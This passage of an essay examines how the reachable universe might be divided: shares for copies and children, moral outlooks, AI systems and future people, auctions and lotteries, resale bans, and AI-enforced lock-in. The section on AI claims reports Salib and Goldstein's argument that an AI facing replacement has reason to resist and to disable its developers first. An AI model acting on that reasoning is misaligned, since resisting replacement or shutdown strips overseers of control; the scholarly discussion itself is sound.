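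A harder problem is that people can multiply. If everyone alive on some future date gets an equal share, each extra person is worth about 2.5 galaxies to whoever controls them. Someone who copied their own mind onto computers 8 billion times would get half of everything. A reader of the LessWrong critique of *AI 2040* expected people to do this, or to have children very fast and secretly train them to be loyal. Another said that some people were already raising children this way openly, with current technology.

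The critic suggested treating all of a person's clones as one owner. This works while the copies are identical, but their experiences would start to differ immediately, and after a thousand years they might have no more in common than cousins. People could also make small changes to a copy and call it somebody new. The critic thought that forcing children to share their parents' aims might violate the universal rights in *AI 2040*, but somebody would have to distinguish such coercion from an ordinary strict upbringing.

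The parties could instead count only people who were alive before anyone knew about the rule. No party could then gain by increasing its population, but everyone born after the cutoff would depend on gifts.

Another answer is to make creators provide for anyone they create out of their own share. The philosopher Eric Rakowski proposed something like this for ordinary families in *Equal Justice* (1991), where parents, rather than everyone else, owe a new child its share. If someone with 2.5 galaxies made four copies of themselves, each of the five would have half a galaxy. This removes the incentive to multiply, and nobody has to decide whether a copy is a new person. Children of large families would get less through no fault of their own, but half a galaxy should still be enough to live comfortably.

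*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a defense of markets and democracy for the far future, discusses the same problem in elections. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy the result. The paper suggests giving no vote to AI systems that only follow a person's orders, since that person already has one, and capping the share of the total vote that all AI systems can hold. The cap would work for galaxies too. If AI systems could never hold more than 10% of the galaxies in total, making another billion AI systems would only take shares from other AI systems.

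### Shares for moral outlooks

Claims could belong to purposes instead of people. For example, a tenth of the galaxies might go to creating as much happiness as possible and another tenth to nature reserves. The probes would carry these instructions, and nobody would own the galaxies in the usual sense.

This could produce results that most people prefer but wouldn't bring about alone. Suppose 100 people each have one galaxy. Keeping a galaxy is worth 1 to its owner, and turning it into a nature reserve is worth 0.02 to each of the 100 people. An owner who decides alone will keep the galaxy, because 0.02 is less than 1. But if all 100 galaxies became reserves, each person would get 2, so everyone would vote for that. Goldstein and Salib cite work by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, who expect public goods like this to become even more important.

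Somebody would have to count the outlooks before dividing the claims among them. If every outlook got an equal share, believers would split into as many sects as they could, just as states would split to get more shares. If shares depended on the number of followers, a census could ask each person to divide 100 points among the purposes they cared about. But people would have reasons to lie, since someone who wanted both settlements and nature reserves might put all 100 points on reserves, expecting many others to support settlements. Religious leaders and governments would also pressure people before the census, and few would trust a count run by either.

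The claims could also be based on either the values people have now or those they would have after thinking more. Some readers of *AI 2040 Plan A* regretted how rarely people now discuss coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI works out what people would want if they had thought for much longer. One of them had no paragraph-long argument that would persuade an average smart person that this was fair. Others apparently worry that the person they became after a thousand years of thought would be a stranger whose wishes shouldn't count as theirs. One proposed fix is to simulate many ways people's thinking could develop and act only where the results agree.

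Whoever built that AI would in effect do the counting, and hardly anybody else could check the result. Giving shares to individuals avoids most of this problem. A person who cares about nature can make their own galaxy a reserve, and people who want the same thing can contract to do it together. That might work with 100 owners, but with 8 billion, many would keep their own galaxies and hope that others gave up theirs. It may therefore be better to set aside part of the universe for purposes such as nature reserves and give the rest to people.

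### AI systems and people not yet born

AI systems might deserve claims because their lives can go well or badly, or they might get claims because they are strong enough to demand them. A system that could launch its own probes would affect the bargaining range as any other power would.

Salib and Goldstein offer a third reason, human safety. In their example, a company has an AI that shares 40% of its goals. The company would do better to replace it with one that shares 80%, so the AI has reason to resist. Each side does best by disabling the other first, even though both would prefer peace. They argue that promising not to shut the AI down doesn't solve this, because people couldn't prove they would keep the promise, and because a right not to be shut down helps the AI only by making people worse off. They therefore favour the small, repeated trades described earlier.

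A gift of galaxies looks more like the promise than like those trades. Each galaxy given to an AI would be one fewer for people, and the AI would have no more reason to keep the peace after receiving it. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein support would let an AI buy a galaxy but wouldn't entitle it to a free one.

If claims can be sold, who receives them first may make little difference in the end. If *Dos Capital* is right that AI systems able to own property would end up with all the capital, they could start with no galaxies and still buy most of them. People who want to limit what AI systems own should probably worry more about resale than about the first allotment.

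People not yet born can't demand anything, and there may be an enormous number of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse have raised the idea of equal shares for everyone, present and future, without endorsing it. If there will be 10⁵² people and the reachable universe has about 10²² stars, each person would get 10⁻³⁰ of a star, which is too little for anyone to claim by launching a probe. The number of future people also depends on what the owners do with their galaxies, so no one can work out the shares until long after someone has taken possession.

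Steiner doesn't think future people can have rights against us. That view is easier to apply, but it seems harsh in a division that would last for billions of years. Two more workable options are to reserve some galaxies for later or to require every settlement to give the people born there a fair share of what it has. The second doesn't depend on guessing how many people will be born.

### Ways of handing out the shares

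Once the parties know who gets a share, they still have to decide which galaxies each owner gets. Suppose A and B have equal claims to 100 galaxies, 50 near and 50 far. A wants to hear from its settlers, so a near galaxy is worth 3 to it and a far one is worth 1. B doesn't care about distance, so every galaxy is worth 1 to it.

| Method | A gets | B gets | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
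| Even split of both regions | 25 near, 25 far | 25 near, 25 far | 100 | 50 |
| Coin toss for everything | All or nothing | All or nothing | 100 on average | 50 on average |
| Coin toss for the two regions | 50 near or 50 far | The other 50 | 100 on average | 50 on average |
| Auction with equal tokens | 50 near | 50 far | 150 | 50 |
| Even split, then a swap | 40 near | 10 near, 50 far | 120 | 60 |

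In the last row, A gives B its 25 far galaxies in return for 15 near ones. A is better off because it cares so much about distance, and B is better off because it has ten more galaxies. Any deal that left A with 34 to 49 near galaxies and B with the rest would be better for both than the even split.

**Fixed regions.** Negotiators could write that deal into the map if they knew what each side wanted. But A would get fewer galaxies if it admitted how much it cared about the near ones, so it might pretend to be indifferent. If both sides seemed indifferent, the negotiators would have no reason to look for a better deal than the even split.

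**Percentage shares** let the owners swap later, when they know more about the galaxies and about themselves. They work much less well if each person owns a small percentage of every galaxy. All 8 billion owners would then have to agree before anyone could build anything, and each could hold out for a better offer. Goldstein and Salib give this as a general reason to avoid splitting property too finely.

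**Lotteries.** A lottery is useful when no one can agree what the galaxies are worth. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, and both sides have an equal chance. But if one coin toss decides everything, the loser gets nothing and, like the state left out of the treaty, has no reason to respect the result. A lottery is much safer for deciding who gets which of several similar parcels, when everyone is sure to get one.

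**Auctions.** According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* describes the type of auction that would determine who gets how many galaxies. The AI Futures Project moved the description out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find it weird. In the table, each side gets the same number of tokens, which can only be spent in the auction. B buys whatever is cheapest, so near and far galaxies end up at the same price and each side can afford 50. A takes all the near ones. This helps A the most and B not at all, because B has no way to charge A for a preference that B doesn't share. B might do better by bidding up the price of near galaxies, if it was willing to risk having to buy them at that price.

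In an auction for money, rich bidders would win whether or not they wanted the galaxies more than others did. If everyone shared the proceeds equally, the result would be close to Steiner's global fund. People who didn't want a galaxy would get cash, but someone who wanted one badly and had no savings might never be able to afford one, even with their share.

### Should owners be able to sell?

Equal shares could soon become unequal if people can sell them, which is the LessWrong critic's main complaint about *AI 2040*. The critic compares the plan to Russia's voucher privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people controlled much of the economy. The claims don't have to be sellable, however.

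The comparison is useful but imperfect, because some of Russia's biggest fortunes came from the "loans for shares" deals of 1995, in which the government gave well-connected banks stakes in oil and metal companies as security for loans it never repaid. A ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented those deals. An agreement on galaxies would need to stop governments from giving unassigned claims to their friends, as well as stopping citizens from selling too cheaply.

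How much sales would concentrate ownership depends on what price people would accept. One reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that sales would concentrate it much, arguing that the claims would be so valuable that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The reader also thought some people would refuse to sell because they hoped new life in their part of the universe would worship them. But if half the world's people each sold 2.5 galaxies for $100, a buyer could get half the reachable universe for $400 billion. Someone who is short of rent and never expects to visit another star might accept that price.

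The critic would make the shares inalienable, so owners couldn't transfer them at all, whether by selling their galaxies, borrowing against them or leasing them out for a thousand years. People in the United States already can't sell their organs or sign away their Social Security benefits, and some trusts stop heirs from handing over their future payments to creditors. The critic thinks galaxies should be treated the same way because, for beings that can live as long as their energy lasts, selling a galaxy means selling years of life.

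A complete ban would also stop trades that help both sides. A and B couldn't swap near galaxies for far ones, so both would have to keep the even split. The critic accepts this loss, but compares the ban to the rule that nobody may sell themselves into slavery, however willingly. The critic also doubts that the galaxies would go to waste, since almost anyone could find a use for theirs, "even something as simple as 'mine it and send the output home to Earth.'"

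Nothing sent from the outer seven-eighths of the reachable volume could get back to Earth, and few people would wait millions of years for a delivery from the rest. Most owners also couldn't build a probe, so they would have to pay somebody to send one, and the natural payment would be part of the galaxy. An owner couldn't give up part of an inalienable share, so it could be useless to a poor owner unless a public programme launched probes for everyone.

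Goldstein and Salib make the strongest case for ordinary property and contracts. They argue that who owns something first doesn't matter much, because trade moves it to whoever values it most. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither man's company dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource gives other people a reason to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a company that grows too powerful. They say clear, individual, medium-sized holdings tend to work best, even if people acquire them by "seizers keepers".

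Much of this depends on constraints that the owners of distant galaxies wouldn't face. No court could break up an estate of a million galaxies once its probes had arrived, as one broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Oil has substitutes, but nobody knows of one for all the matter and energy in the universe. "Whoever values it most" also means whoever will pay the most, which favours people who are already rich. Goldstein and Salib accept that markets alone can leave people too unequal, and would correct this with taxes and transfers, but collecting taxes between galaxies would require something like a nightwatchman. They also tolerate seizers keepers without accounting for the launch race that such a rule would encourage.

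Goldstein and Salib's argument for contracts is stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse had worried that parties who all want as many resources as possible, and don't care when they get them, would have nothing to trade. Goldstein and Salib reply that one civilisation could specialise in engines and another in turning matter into computers. Both would end up with more resources, because better engines would let them reach galaxies that would otherwise be out of range. An owner who could sign contracts but not sell the galaxy could still make this kind of deal.

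It may therefore be enough to ban sales for money while allowing owners to swap galaxies and hire each other. A and B could make their trade, but a billionaire couldn't buy out people who were behind on their rent. People would try to get around the rule, perhaps by secretly paying somebody to swap a giant galaxy for a dwarf. Officials could limit this by allowing swaps only when the galaxies on each side have roughly equal total light output. But the limit would also block some honest trades, including A's trade of 25 galaxies for 15.

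The 10% that *AI 2040* reserves for people who behaved altruistically comes to 2 billion galaxies. If a million people qualified and everyone shared the other 90% equally, each altruist would get 2,000 galaxies on top of the ordinary 2.25. A prize that large would strongly tempt people to game the criteria, as the LessWrong critic fears. If the judges counted donations, for example, the rich could buy their way in. The judges could consider only what people did before the prize was announced, since nobody could have faked that to win it, but then the prize couldn't encourage anyone to behave better.

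## Does dividing now lock in present values?

A division can stop a launch race only if everyone expects it to hold, even against a later government that would like to change it. But that same permanence would prevent a wiser generation from correcting it. People in 2500 might conclude that the shares were unjust, or that nobody should own a galaxy at all, and still be bound by a division made in the 2030s.

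*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* compares premature claims in space to an imaginary treaty of 1700, in which England gives the other major powers parts of Canada and gets the rest of the Milky Way in return. Hardly anyone would feel bound by that treaty today, because the powers of 1700 didn't represent people living now and had no idea how much they were giving away.

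Nobody in 1700 could have made such a treaty last. With advanced AI, a government might be able to.

### How AI could preserve an agreement

In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. They call a feature of the world locked in once the range of ways it could plausibly turn out has become much smaller. The feature may still change, but only within that narrower range.

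In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill summarises how a government could preserve a constitution this way:

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the system enough power to do so, for example by making all police and military robots obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies in several places, so that no single accident can destroy the system.
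4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the working versions haven't drifted from their goals.

Human institutions have no equivalent to the last step, in which this government could bring back the original interpreter and ask what was meant. American judges cannot consult James Madison, so they have to work out what he meant.

Two countries could preserve a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. The nightwatchmen described earlier would be this kind of institution, and Forethought accepts that creating them would be a lock-in event.

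### Ownership, rules and moral views

A division could lock in who owns the galaxies, what owners may do with them, and which moral views have resources behind them. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly distinguishes between distributions of power, institutional arrangements and values.

Assigning ownership of the universe now doesn't have to fix the owners' values or the rules they must follow. The Grosvenor family still owns land in London that it acquired through a marriage in 1677. Parliament has since changed what landlords may do, and has let some tenants buy their houses from the family against its wishes. The family's moral views have presumably changed a good deal too.

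A launch race is a contest over ownership, so a division most needs to settle who owns what. In principle, later people could still change the rules on use, and owners could change their minds. But ownership alone has lasting effects. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out that if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Some owners would trade or give systems away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

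### The case for thinking first

How much this matters depends on how easy it is to make a good future. In "No Easy Eutopia", part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target, which people would probably have to aim at deliberately. In their model, the value of the future is the product of how well people do on several independent challenges, such as the treatment of digital minds and the use of space. If people achieved 80% of what was possible on each of ten challenges, they would get about 11% of the possible value (0.8¹⁰).

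If the model is right, a few moral mistakes could prevent a peaceful, rich and fairly decent civilisation from achieving most of what it might have. The model is open to dispute because it assumes that one serious failure ruins everything else. If success at each challenge instead added to the total, the same civilisation would achieve 80% of the possible value, and a flawed division would be much less tragic.

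In *The Precipice*, Ord recommends a "long reflection", in which humanity, once it had made itself safe from catastrophe, would take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future it wanted. People would need to be confident enough about the broad direction before each irreversible step, but he doesn't think they would have to answer every moral question first. The first interstellar launch would be one of these irreversible steps.

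If the universe isn't divided until an intelligence explosion, negotiators might have too little time to decide well. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's technological progress squeezed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

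AI advisers could speed up the thinking. One reader of *AI 2040* asked why its delegates didn't have their AI systems solve moral philosophy before negotiating. A co-author replied that using AI this way was basically the right move, but conceded that AI systems might not become good enough at philosophy by default.

Ord's proposal still requires preventing a race. 80,000 Hours warns that if groups rush to settle space independently, getting everyone to agree to a period of reflection could become far harder. Supporters of an advance division can therefore argue that fixed shares would make the reflection possible, because nobody would need to launch while it lasted. The parties could assign ownership now and postpone all settlement.

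People who already owned the galaxies would have a stake in any later conclusion about what to do with them. If a thousand years of thought showed that half the universe should be left alone, each owner would have to give up half of what they had, and some would find reasons to doubt the conclusion.

### Many owners or one

Supporters of a division also reply that ownership may become permanent with or without an agreement, because the winner of a race could keep what it took. They would rather have thousands of owners with different views than a single owner.

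An equal split among moral outlooks is safer than letting one outlook take everything, but it doesn't raise the expected value by itself. Suppose one of ten outlooks would produce 10 units of value from each galaxy, while the other nine would produce only 1. If one outlook, chosen at random, takes everything, there is a nine in ten chance that every galaxy produces only 1. An equal split guarantees that a tenth of the galaxies go to the best outlook. The expected value is 1.9 per galaxy in both cases.

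A split does better than a single winner if owners learn from each other. If three of the other nine owners adopted the best outlook after seeing its results, the average would rise to 4.6. A single winner with a poor outlook would have no neighbour to learn from. A split would also do better if races tend to favour people who care only about grabbing resources, as Hanson's model suggests, because the winner would then be worse than a random choice.

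Goldstein and Salib find a reason for optimism in the history of industrial capitalism. Marx saw real dangers in it, such as falling wages and concentrated power, and predicted a crisis that would require a completely different system. Wages today are far higher than in his time, and Goldstein and Salib credit liberal institutions with steering the early industrial countries away from the worst outcomes. But those countries' parliaments could tax owners and change property law as problems appeared, so the example supports a division in which somebody keeps that power much more than one that nobody can amend.

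### Owners who stop changing their minds

The defence assumes that owners will stay open to persuasion. MacAskill describes several ways in which they might not.

Owners might live forever. In Forethought's example, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the government, police and army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely, and a division that protected owners from their neighbours would prevent most of it.

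They might also design their successors. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation takes over. Moral progress may work similarly, so it might end, even without a dictator, if parents or AI companies could choose the next generation's beliefs.

Finally, owners might alter themselves. A religious believer could choose to be permanently certain of their faith. Others might do the same under social pressure, to prove they would never adopt views their community found disgusting.

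Splitting the universe among many owners might therefore preserve a wide variety of present opinions but leave no one able to improve on them. The agreement could forbid people from making their own or their children's beliefs unchangeable, but enforcing this would require a nightwatchman to inspect minds as well as launchers, which many owners would consider worse than letting some beliefs become permanent.

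Dividing the universe now would give nothing to views that nobody holds yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse list decolonisation, environmentalism and animal rights among the movements that spread between 1925 and 2025. If governments had divided the galaxies in 1925, Britain would have expected to control India's share, and few negotiators would have considered what owners might do to animals. People later adopted these ideas even though nobody had set resources aside for them, so a new view can still win over existing owners. That would be much harder if the owners had already fixed their beliefs.

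### What happens to the unassigned part

One compromise is to assign only part of the universe now. Whether this brings back the race to launch first depends on what each party expects to get from the rest.

Take a scheme that gives America and China 5% each, or a billion galaxies apiece, and leaves the other 90% for later. A surprise launch would win either of them 40% of the unassigned part, which is 36% of the whole, but would cost it the share it already had. If we count only assigned shares, the earlier condition q·s ≥ r becomes

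q × 0.05 ≥ 0.36

No level of trust is enough, because the reward for seizing unassigned galaxies is about seven times the share at stake.

Each country will also expect something from later rounds. If America expects a fraction e of the remaining 90%, it waits when

q × (0.05 + 0.9e) ≥ 0.36

If America expects to get half of the later rounds (e = 0.5), waiting is worth 0.5, and its trust in China, q, must be at least 0.72 for it to wait. If it is falling behind and expects only 0.3 of the later rounds, waiting is worth 0.32, and it should launch even if it trusts China completely. The same is true for any e below about 0.34. Staging works only while both countries are fairly confident of doing well in later rounds, and it requires them to trust each other to keep promises that neither has made yet.

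All this assumes that both keep wanting more. A government that would be satisfied with a billion galaxies has little reason to risk them.

The *AI 2040* supplement's rounds of 10% could take place now, in 100 years, in 1,000 years and so on, each ten times as far off as the last. People would then assign 60% within a million years and lose very little to cosmic expansion. The tenth round would come in 10 billion years, after most of the galaxies had moved out of reach.

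The early rounds would come soon enough to correct mistakes. After a century, no probe could be more than 100 light-years away. New instructions sent then would reach a probe travelling at 0.99c about 9,900 light-years out, still inside the Milky Way, but they would work only if the probe had been built to follow them. Before each round, the parties would race again, competing for bargaining power if a launch ban held or launching probes if it didn't. Fixing everyone's percentage of all future rounds would prevent that, but it would also settle ownership now.

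The reachable universe could be divided in stages, by distance. Assigning only the first 1,000 light-years now, and further shells later, would cover the stars where a short head start matters most. It would also make cheating easy to define, since any probe that wasn't going to stop inside the boundary would break the rule.

But the first zone would hold only about 17 million star systems at Sandberg's density, or one for every 480 people. Anyone who wants as much as possible would have hardly any reason to comply for the sake of their assigned share, since it would be almost nothing compared with what lies outside. The zone would also supply the energy for a second wave of faster probes, and owners near its edge would start closest to the next shell. The parties would need guards at the boundary or a firm limit on launchers inside the zone.

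A reserve for future claimants differs from an unassigned region because the agreement would forbid all present parties to take it. Someone could still try to claim it. For example, companies have already applied, outside the seabed treaty, to mine areas that the International Seabed Authority had reserved for others.

The present powers could also agree to divide the reserve among themselves. If they had set aside half the universe, this would double each power's holding, and the people who lost out might not have been born yet. Trustees could block the division if they had a veto and some force to back it up. Alternatively, each owner could keep half of their own galaxies empty. Rivals would then have no unclaimed region to race for, but somebody would have to stop owners from using their own reserves.

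**Expiry dates** are the most likely to restart the race, because settlers would remain after their claims ended. A party that expected its title to lapse in 1,000 years would try to occupy as much as possible before then, and if defence were easy, it could ignore the next division. Owners would also have less reason to conserve energy they might lose.

It would be safer for the agreement to expire before anyone leaves, with a launch ban as the default if the parties fail to renew it. They could also let only the rules on use expire and keep ownership unchanged. That would let each generation reconsider what owners may do without reopening the competition for the galaxies.

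### How much can the parties leave open?

We can estimate how much of the universe two powers could leave for later people to assign as they liked. Call that fraction F, and let the powers split the rest equally. If neither counts on getting anything from the open part, each will wait only when q(1 − F)/2 is at least r, which gives

F ≤ 1 − 2r/q

| Share a surprise launch would win (r) | Most the powers can leave open with complete trust | Most they can leave open if q is 0.8 |
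|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | Nothing |
| 0.3 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 87.5% |

These limits are pessimistic, since each power would probably hope to get some of the open part. The conflict between stopping a race and letting people correct the division also depends on how much either power could grab. If either could grab 40% of everything, the two have to promise each other nearly all of it now. If inspectors or nightwatchmen could cut that to 5%, the powers could leave nine-tenths for people who had thought about it longer. Better enforcement would therefore do more for future generations than a cleverer schedule.

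The enforcers would then have to be hard to change, so some of the lock-in would move from the map of claims to the rules the enforcers follow. A mistake in those rules could last as long as a mistake in the map.

### Fixing procedures instead of shares

*Carving up the future* recommends focusing on processes over outcomes because people today understand so little about what they are dividing. The parties could guarantee each power a minimum share and agree now on how later people will allocate the rest. This should reduce jockeying if the method doesn't depend on who is strongest at the time of allocation. A lottery or an equal vote for each living person would meet that condition, though a vote would need protection against people who copied themselves. The 2025 night-watchman proposal suggests resolving unclear rules through a fair bargain in proportion to each country's power, but that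 method would depend on who is strongest.

That proposal would let a consensus of the world's major powers change the night watchman's duties. It doesn't name America or China, because neither may matter in a century. But somebody has to decide which countries count as major powers, and countries would compete for a place on the list. Requiring consensus also gives each power a veto, which makes corrections difficult. If each of two powers has a 90% chance of accepting a good change, and they decide independently, the change passes 81% of the time. With ten such powers, it passes 35% of the time.

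Procedures can also outlast the reasons for choosing them. Forethought notes that most democracies still use plurality rule, even though researchers have known of better voting methods for decades. One reason it gives is that a new method would take power from those who benefit from the old one. The parties to a division might be equally reluctant to replace a bad amendment rule.

I think the most promising arrangement would make the guaranteed shares very hard to change and the rules on use somewhat easier to change, as long as any new rule applied to every owner. A power wouldn't need to fear that an amendment would give its galaxies to a rival, a fear that would tempt it to launch first. Some amendments would still hurt one side more than another. For example, a ban on converting stars into computers would prevent almost everything planned by an owner who wanted to run digital minds, but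 would barely affect one who wanted nature reserves.

A few bans could be nearly permanent from the start. *Carving up the future* suggests bans on immortal sadistic dictators, on forcing people to live forever, and on designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering. Most governments could probably accept these bans today. Enforcing the last one would be much harder, because nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a digital mind is suffering, let alone lying about it.
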